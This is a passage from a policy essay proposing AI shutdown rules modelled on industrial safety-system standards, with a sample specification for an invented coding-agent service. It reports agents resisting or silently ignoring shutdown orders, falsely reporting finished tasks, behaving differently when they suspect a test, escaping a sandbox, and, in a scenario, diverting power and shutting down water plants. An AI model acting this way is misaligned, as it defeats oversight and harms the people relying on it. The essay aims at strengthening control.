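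The score measures an ability the researchers asked for, and doesn't show whether a model uses it unprompted or acts on it. It also depends partly on style. Every model in a related check rated conversations written by Claude as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. Li and colleagues corrected for some of this effect. The newest models they tested date from early 2026, and later ones may well score higher.

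If a model recognises that it is being tested, the results can be distorted in either direction. In Google DeepMind's second condition, which included the advance warning, 89 per cent of Gemini's failures involved speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle. One of the researchers compared it to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game. Suspicion of a test probably increased resistance in that condition. When Chen and colleagues told GPT-4.1 that a scenario was real, it took risky actions in 21.25 per cent of 400 cases, against 18.75 per cent when they told it the scenario was simulated. The difference is only ten cases and may be chance.

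Realistic material makes shutdown tests harder to recognize. Biyani and colleagues had two outside models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from a test. Transcripts based on developer sessions averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 that the same models gave to a reference set of real conversations, while those based on benchmarks averaged at least 0.95. But inserting the stop order had raised the developer sessions' score from 0.43 to 0.79, so the order itself was much of the reason they looked like tests.

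### What plants learned from Triton

Plant engineers have also faced intelligent opponents, though from outside the process. In 2017 attackers broke into the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and reached its safety controllers, the programmable units that shut the process down when it becomes dangerous. Their malware, Triton, could rewrite a controller's instructions. An attacker could have used it to disable the automatic shutdowns and then driven the process into danger while the operators believed they were still protected.

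The attackers appear to have made a mistake. The controllers' duplicate processors detected that their programs no longer matched, so the controllers shut the plant down, which was their fail-safe default. The investigation that followed uncovered the malware. A more careful intruder might never have triggered the fail-safe.

The controllers had a physical key switch that could block reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes. The manufacturer, Schneider Electric, told its customers to keep the switch out of that position, lock the cabinets and isolate the safety network. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 already required companies to assess the security of their safety instrumented systems, and the separate IEC 62443 family of standards covers the security of industrial control systems generally. Many plants also have a hard-wired final stop button connected directly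 to the valves or breakers, with no software in between. Malware can't alter that connection, but it may mislead operators into thinking they don't need to press the button.

The AI case is harder in one respect, because the attackers who used the Triton malware had to break in, whereas an AI agent is already inside the system with a login and work to do. The experiments and the plants' experience suggest five rules.

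### Five rules, and what nobody has proved

Operators should put the stop where the agent can neither read nor change it. As an equivalent of the key switch, they could require someone at the machine to approve any change to the stop path's software with a physical key. A company that owns its servers can also fit a breaker that no program controls, as the equivalent of hard-wiring. Secrecy matters because the agent could otherwise stay just below the trip limits or act before a stop. A company can't hide the idea of an off-switch from a model that has learned from public text, but it can hide its thresholds, drill dates and control accounts from the agent while showing them to inspectors. No such barrier has been proven to hold against an agent skilled at finding software flaws, and OpenAI's test network did not hold against one in July.

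Stop orders need authentication, and the harness or server should do the checking. In Biyani and colleagues' tests the model checked the signature and sometimes carried on anyway. If a separate program checks it and cuts the connection, the model has no decision to make. The proof required should also depend on the order. Suppose that ignoring a genuine stop order would cost the valve-buying agent's owner $10,000, and obeying a false one would cost $200. The harness should then pause the agent if there is even a 2 per cent chance that the order is genuine:

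200 ÷ (10,000 + 200) ≈ 0.02

Orders to delete files or hand over administrator rights, which did the damage in the impostor case, deserve much stricter proof. How well this would work under attack is still unproven. An attacker could keep an agent paused by sending false orders all day, and staff might lose the signing key in an emergency when they need it.

The first safeguard, before any stop mechanism, is to limit what an agent is permitted to do. Shapira and colleagues gave their agents unrestricted use of the command line and let them edit their own operating instructions, which made a successful impersonation far more damaging. None of the experiments described here compared the same agents with broad and narrow permissions, so the size of the benefit and the loss of usefulness are both guesses.

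The operator should never accept the agent's own report that it has stopped. Agents in the two-week trial several times reported finishing tasks they had not finished, including the deletion of confidential information that was still accessible. Agents can also disobey without saying so. In 77 per cent of the failures in the tests with unsigned orders, the agent neither stopped nor refused, and it usually carried on working. A model's stated choices are also a poor guide to its actions. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to choose between a safe and a risky action, it chose the risky one 13.5 per cent of the time, but when acting as an agent it took risky actions in 20 per cent of cases.

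Operators should confirm that an agent has stopped by checking server logs, account records and network traffic that the agent can't edit. Even then, they can't rule out that an unknown copy or second harness is still running.

Drills should come without warning and interrupt real work. If a company routinely stops genuine jobs at random and later resumes them, the agent cannot tell a drill from a real stop. The best time is probably well into a session. In the developer sessions, the outside models' estimated probability that they were looking at a test was 0.85 for early stop orders and 0.74 for late ones. The company would lose some work, and would have to keep drill dates out of any calendar or message that its agents can read.

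No one has shown that drills, even unannounced ones, predict how a misbehaving agent would respond to a shutdown order. Such an agent can see from its own record that it has done something its operator would want to stop. That is a clue that the shutdown is real, and no drill can remove it. A company could test for this effect by stopping sessions in which its monitor has flagged minor violations and comparing how often agents obey there and in ordinary sessions. If the flagged agents obey less often, the ordinary drills are making the model look safer than it is.

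## What would an AI shutdown rule written like an industrial one say?

IEC 61511 requires a safety requirements specification before engineers build an automatic shutdown for a plant. The specification sets out what the shutdown has to do and how reliably. The standard's first edition (IEC, 2003), since replaced, listed 27 things the specification must cover. They include the safe state, the set points, the response time, the required SIL, the highest acceptable rate of spurious trips, the manual stop, the rules for bypassing and resetting the system, and the interval between tests. A separate assessment identifies the hazards.

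The entries depend on one another. A Kenexis podcast (2025) notes that the current edition ties the response time to the process safety time, so engineers must estimate the process safety time before they can choose a response time. IEC also wanted every requirement to be clear, precise, verifiable, maintainable and feasible. The EU AI Act's "halt in a safe state" fails at least one of these tests, because nobody can verify that a system has halted safely until someone defines the safe state.

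### A specification for an invented service

Suppose a company runs coding agents for 2,000 business customers. Each agent can read and change its customer's code and log in to the customer's cloud accounts. The company wrote the harness, runs it on a cloud provider's servers, and pays a developer for access to the model. The agents run 20,000 sessions a day.

The specification below covers one hazard, and all its figures are illustrative.

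| Item | Entry | What the company cannot specify |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | An agent uses a customer's credentials to enter or damage systems outside its task | How often this will happen |
| Safe state | The agent has no working credentials or scheduled jobs, and the customer's live software is the last version a person approved | A way to bring back data that has left |
| Trip condition | The agent contacts an unapproved address, uses a credential the harness did not issue, or tries to edit a log | A condition that catches harmful code written within the agent's permissions |
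| Response time | The harness blocks the action at once, and all the agent's credentials stop working within 60 seconds | How long a hidden second copy would take to do harm |
| Integrity target | The stop fails on no more than one order in 1,000 | A target for detecting danger |
| Spurious trips | No more than 20 a day, or one session in 1,000 | |
| Loss of signal | After 30 seconds without a heartbeat from the monitor, the harness blocks all actions | |
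| Manual stop | Customers can stop their own agents and the on-call engineer can stop all of them, without using the harness or the monitor | Whether anyone will decide to in time |
| Bypass | Two people must approve it, for an hour at a time and four hours a year | |
| Reset | A named person restarts the agents after reviewing written evidence | Proof that the model won't do it again |
| Testing | 30 unannounced stops a day, and a stop of the whole service twice a year | How well the trips would catch a new kind of misbehaviour |

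The company can fill in most of the entries about the stop mechanism. At 30 tests a day, it would take 100 days to collect the 3,000 successes that support the integrity target. The gaps are mostly about what the agent might do and whether anyone would notice. A regulator should want those gaps in writing, because requiring every entry to be complete would encourage companies to make up answers.

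IEC requires engineers to identify states that are safe individually but create a new hazard when they occur together, such as several vessels venting into the same relief system. Stopping one customer's agent is usually harmless. But if 200 customers, one in ten, are halfway through releasing new software when the whole service stops, they all need help at once. If the company's staff can help only 20 at a time, the specification should require the harness to finish or reverse a release automatically.

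The 2003 edition also restricted AI directly. A company that wanted to use a general-purpose logic unit for a SIL 2 function based on the unit's past performance needed an assessment showing that the unit did not use AI. The invented service could follow the same principle by using conventional software to decide the trips in the table. An AI monitor could trigger additional stops, but the company would not rely on it to meet the target.

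### Who may order the stop

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) criticizes proposed kill switches for leaving three things "dangerously unclear": who pulls the trigger, what it shuts off and when that is justified. A specification can answer much of the second question and some of the third. The first is mainly a legal question, for industrial plants as well as for AI.

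US federal rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". Perez explains that the worker who notices a hazard may not be one of them, and that federal law gives that worker only a right to refuse work he reasonably believes would cause death or serious injury. California went further after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. Its refinery standard requires employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown because of a process safety hazard, and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one.

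The gap between noticing a problem and acting on it is wider in AI because the people who notice and the people who can act work for different companies. Customers of the invented service may see the damage first, but they can stop only their own agents. The developer can stop the model and the cloud company can shut down the servers, but neither knows what the agents are supposed to be doing. A government agency may have the legal power to order a halt but no way to carry it out.

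A rule modelled on California's could let any employee of these companies request a stop and let the service's on-call engineer order one without a manager's approval. The developer and the cloud company could act on their own if the engineer did not answer within, say, 15 minutes. They should normally wait that long because their stops might also cut off unrelated customers.

In June, OpenAI staff who already had the authority to stop a test investigated an alert and let the test continue, so a right to recommend a stop would have done little there. It would help more to require anyone who rejects a recommendation to record the reason and send it to someone outside the team.

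Outsiders also need a quick way to report problems. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* points out that a developer who notices a serious problem in another company's system could spend hours or days finding the right people and persuading them to act. A contact point staffed at all hours would be a cheap remedy. People also have to know about the manual stop. After the fatal escalator accident in February, Boston's transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the emergency buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody used the stop within about two minutes. Such reminders cost little, though one rescue can't prove that the campaign worked.

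### When the government gives the order

Existing safety laws give officials different degrees of power. Perez notes that a US workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant, because the Secretary of Labor has to ask a federal court for an order. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue its own order, lasting up to 60 days, if going to court first is impracticable. European law requires governments to prohibit a major chemical site from operating if its safety measures are seriously deficient.

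The Clean Air Act is probably the best model for AI, since a court may be too slow for the first hours of an emergency but should have a say in a long shutdown. The rule might let an agency stop the invented service for seven days, after which only a court could extend the order. The order should name the systems it covers and the evidence against each one. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a court blocked a six-month halt to deepwater drilling, partly because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government replaced the halt with another that had the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

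The government has already stopped an AI model without answering Klaassen and Frazier's questions, so they are not a reason to put off legislation. On the June order against Anthropic, Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's view that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided it used a fair and transparent process set out in law. Without such a law, companies have less protection against misuse of a power that officials already have.

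### Switching the protection off

A bypass disables a shutdown function while the process keeps running, usually so that staff can test or repair something. The IEC required designers to minimise the need for bypasses and to protect the bypass switches with keys or passwords. An alarm or a written procedure had to alert the operator to any bypass, and the manual stop had to keep working during it.

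IEC also covered faults in the shutdown system itself. If a plant kept running while staff repaired a part that had no backup, other measures had to reduce the risk by at least as much as the missing protection did. If the repair took longer than the reliability calculation assumed, the plant had to take a specified action, such as shutting down. Kenexis adds that moving the plant to a different operating state may sometimes be better than a full shutdown.

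AI companies bypass protections too. OpenAI switched off some safeguards for the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face, and AISI switched off misuse filters before its own incident. They had good reason to, since a test of hacking ability needs a model that will try to hack. But OpenAI relied instead on a sandbox that failed to contain the model, and AISI had left internet access open. A rule like IEC's would have required both to show beforehand that the remaining protections reduced the risk by as much as the ones they removed.

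The invented service needs a strict time limit because bypasses quickly use up the integrity target. If staff disable the stop for four hours every month, it is unavailable for 48 hours a year:

48 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 0.0055

That is more than five times the permitted failure rate of 0.001, even if the mechanism never breaks. Four hours of bypass a year gives about 0.0005, which leaves roughly half the allowance for faults. For longer work, the company would have to pause the agents first. The calculation assumes that danger is no more likely during a bypass than at other times, which is optimistic if staff disable the stop to test risky behaviour.

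The on-call engineer and a member of a separate safety team would both have to approve each bypass, and neither could be responsible for the job the stop was interrupting. No agent could request or approve a bypass. A record would show who approved the bypass and why, which sessions it affected, what protection replaced the stop, and when it ended. The agents must not be able to edit this record. The bypass should end automatically because people forget to cancel it.

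### Letting the agents run again

The IEC required the specification to cover restarting as well as stopping. Perez found that no AI instrument he surveyed fully specifies when a stopped system may resume.

Aviation has a well-developed procedure for grounding aircraft and returning them to service. After two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019. It lifted the order 20 months later, once it had specified the work that every aircraft needed before flying again. The aircraft returned when there was proof that the risk had gone. Perez notes that the grounding had no end date and did not depend on investigators finishing their work on the accidents.

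An AI company can seldom offer proof of that kind. Boeing's engineers could trace the problem to particular software and a sensor, but a developer may never learn why a model misbehaved. It can more easily show that the same behaviour would no longer do harm. Before restarting all its agents, the invented service would need:

- a record of what the agents did and which credentials they reached;
- confirmation that staff had replaced those credentials and cancelled any remaining jobs;
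- a change that would have prevented the harm, tested on the recorded incident and on variations of it;
- written replies from every team that had reported unusual behaviour by the same agents.

In July, such replies might have shown OpenAI's leaders the importance of the agents' message board before they restarted the tests.

For a single agent, the customer and the on-call engineer could sign off on the restart. For the whole service, a head of safety whose pay does not depend on sales should sign, along with the developer if its model contributed to the problem. After a government order, the agency would decide whether to allow a restart, with advice from an independent assessor and within a fixed time so that delay could not prolong the stop.

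The agents could then return in stages, starting with 1 per cent of sessions, which is only 200 a day. If none goes wrong on the first day, the rule of three implies only that the failure rate is probably below 1.5 per cent. A staged return would therefore catch a frequent fault but could easily miss a rare one.

Small stops need simpler rules. California's PAUSE Act, a bill that did not become law, would have required the operator of a companion chatbot to stop it from replying when a user showed credible signs of crisis twice within 72 hours. The pause would have lasted until a human moderator had reviewed the context and decided what to do.

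### A device, a target or an argued case

A regulator could turn a specification like this into law by prescribing a device, setting a performance target, or requiring each company to argue that its protections are adequate.

| Form of rule | Industrial example | For the invented service | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed device | The stop button on an escalator | A stop control on every customer's account page | The company can fit the button and neglect what it connects to |
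| Performance target | A SIL | All credentials stop working within 60 seconds in 999 of 1,000 trials | It covers only what the trials measure |
| Argued case | The safety report that a major chemical site must produce in Europe | A reasoned document showing why the trips and permissions are adequate | The regulator needs experts who can find the flaws in it |

A prescribed device is the easiest to inspect, and it works well on escalators because they are similar. AI products differ more and change quickly, so a detailed description of the device could soon become outdated.

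A target lets companies choose the design, but they may design it to pass the test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to cheat emissions tests, and an AI company could similarly make its stop work best in the sessions it expects inspectors to choose. Unannounced trials reduce this risk.

An argued case can cover matters that nobody can quantify well, such as whether the trip conditions are right. But it takes the most work to write and review, and a weak regulator may approve whatever it receives.

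Industrial regulation combines these approaches. According to Perez, the law requires plant operators to show that their protections are adequate, while technical standards specify how reliably a shutdown system must perform. An AI rule could likewise prescribe a manual stop, a separate stop path and a protected log, set a reliability target for the stop mechanism, and require a reasoned case for the trip conditions, the safe state and the restart.

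### Perez's wider proposal

A specification covers what one company can do, but an agent may depend on several companies. Perez identifies six places where someone could halt an agent and finds that no instrument in force covers three of them: the servers that run the harness, the processors and the power supply. He proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at each of the six places. He would also give public authorities an emergency power over the infrastructure, and give regulators and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence that a stop requires.

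The second part of his proposal is to prepare for a stop that fails or comes too late. He compares the proposal to climate policy, which tries both to limit warming and to prepare for its effects. In one of his scenarios, an agent diverts electricity to its own computing and shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Stopping the agent does not restart the plants, which take days to return to capacity, so the country needs another source of water even if its off-switch works. An accident that doesn't involve AI could create the same need. In September 2026, a bloom of bacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity.

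The emergency power over infrastructure is the most contentious part, because shutting down a data centre to stop one agent would interrupt everyone else who uses it, and a government could abuse the power. Perez acknowledges that a stop regime must consider the danger of stopping too much as well as too little. A reasonable compromise would allow the power only when narrower stops had failed or could not work in time, and each order would expire quickly.

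The right to evidence is easier to defend and might prevent more mistakes. In June the government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the model was, and outsiders had little way to judge who was right. An independent evaluator with access to the model and the government's technical evidence could have narrowed the dispute before anyone lost service.

### A false baseline of safety?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes H.R. 9917. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he warns that a mandate could create "a sort of false baseline of safety", where companies meet only the government's minimum requirements instead of competing to be safer. He also thinks it very unlikely that the government could use such a law in time to deal with a cyber intrusion.

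Both points have some merit. The stop mechanism is the easiest part to test, so a company could pass every trial and still fail to notice a dangerous agent. The government may also not know in time which company to send an order to, as in the Hugging Face attack.

But the worry about a minimum standard assumes that companies would otherwise compete to exceed it, and there is little sign of that so far. Perez found no commitment to interruptibility in the leading developers' safety policies, and most organisations in the Kiteworks survey had no tested way to stop an active agent. A modest minimum would be an improvement for them. In *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the bill's sponsor makes a related argument, citing the summer's incidents and warning that models become better at escaping their controls as they become more capable.

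Thierer also fears for innovation, and says the bill's approach could put American AI companies at a disadvantage because American law does not govern Chinese systems. *Reason* compares AI to commercial drones, and blames years of approvals and paperwork for America's weak drone industry. This is a better argument against requiring approval of a long safety case before every release than against requiring a working stop. A regulator could limit the burden by requiring safety cases only for agents that can do serious damage.

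Finally, he worries that a government could abuse a kill switch over a communications technology, which would threaten free speech. A 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly because of such fears, according to Reason. Narrow triggers, short orders and court review would reduce the danger but not remove it.

The form of the rule could also make a false baseline less likely. Customers could compare companies if each had to publish how often its stops failed in independent trials, how long it operated with protections bypassed and how many planted attacks its monitors missed. A company that did better than the minimum could then advertise its results.
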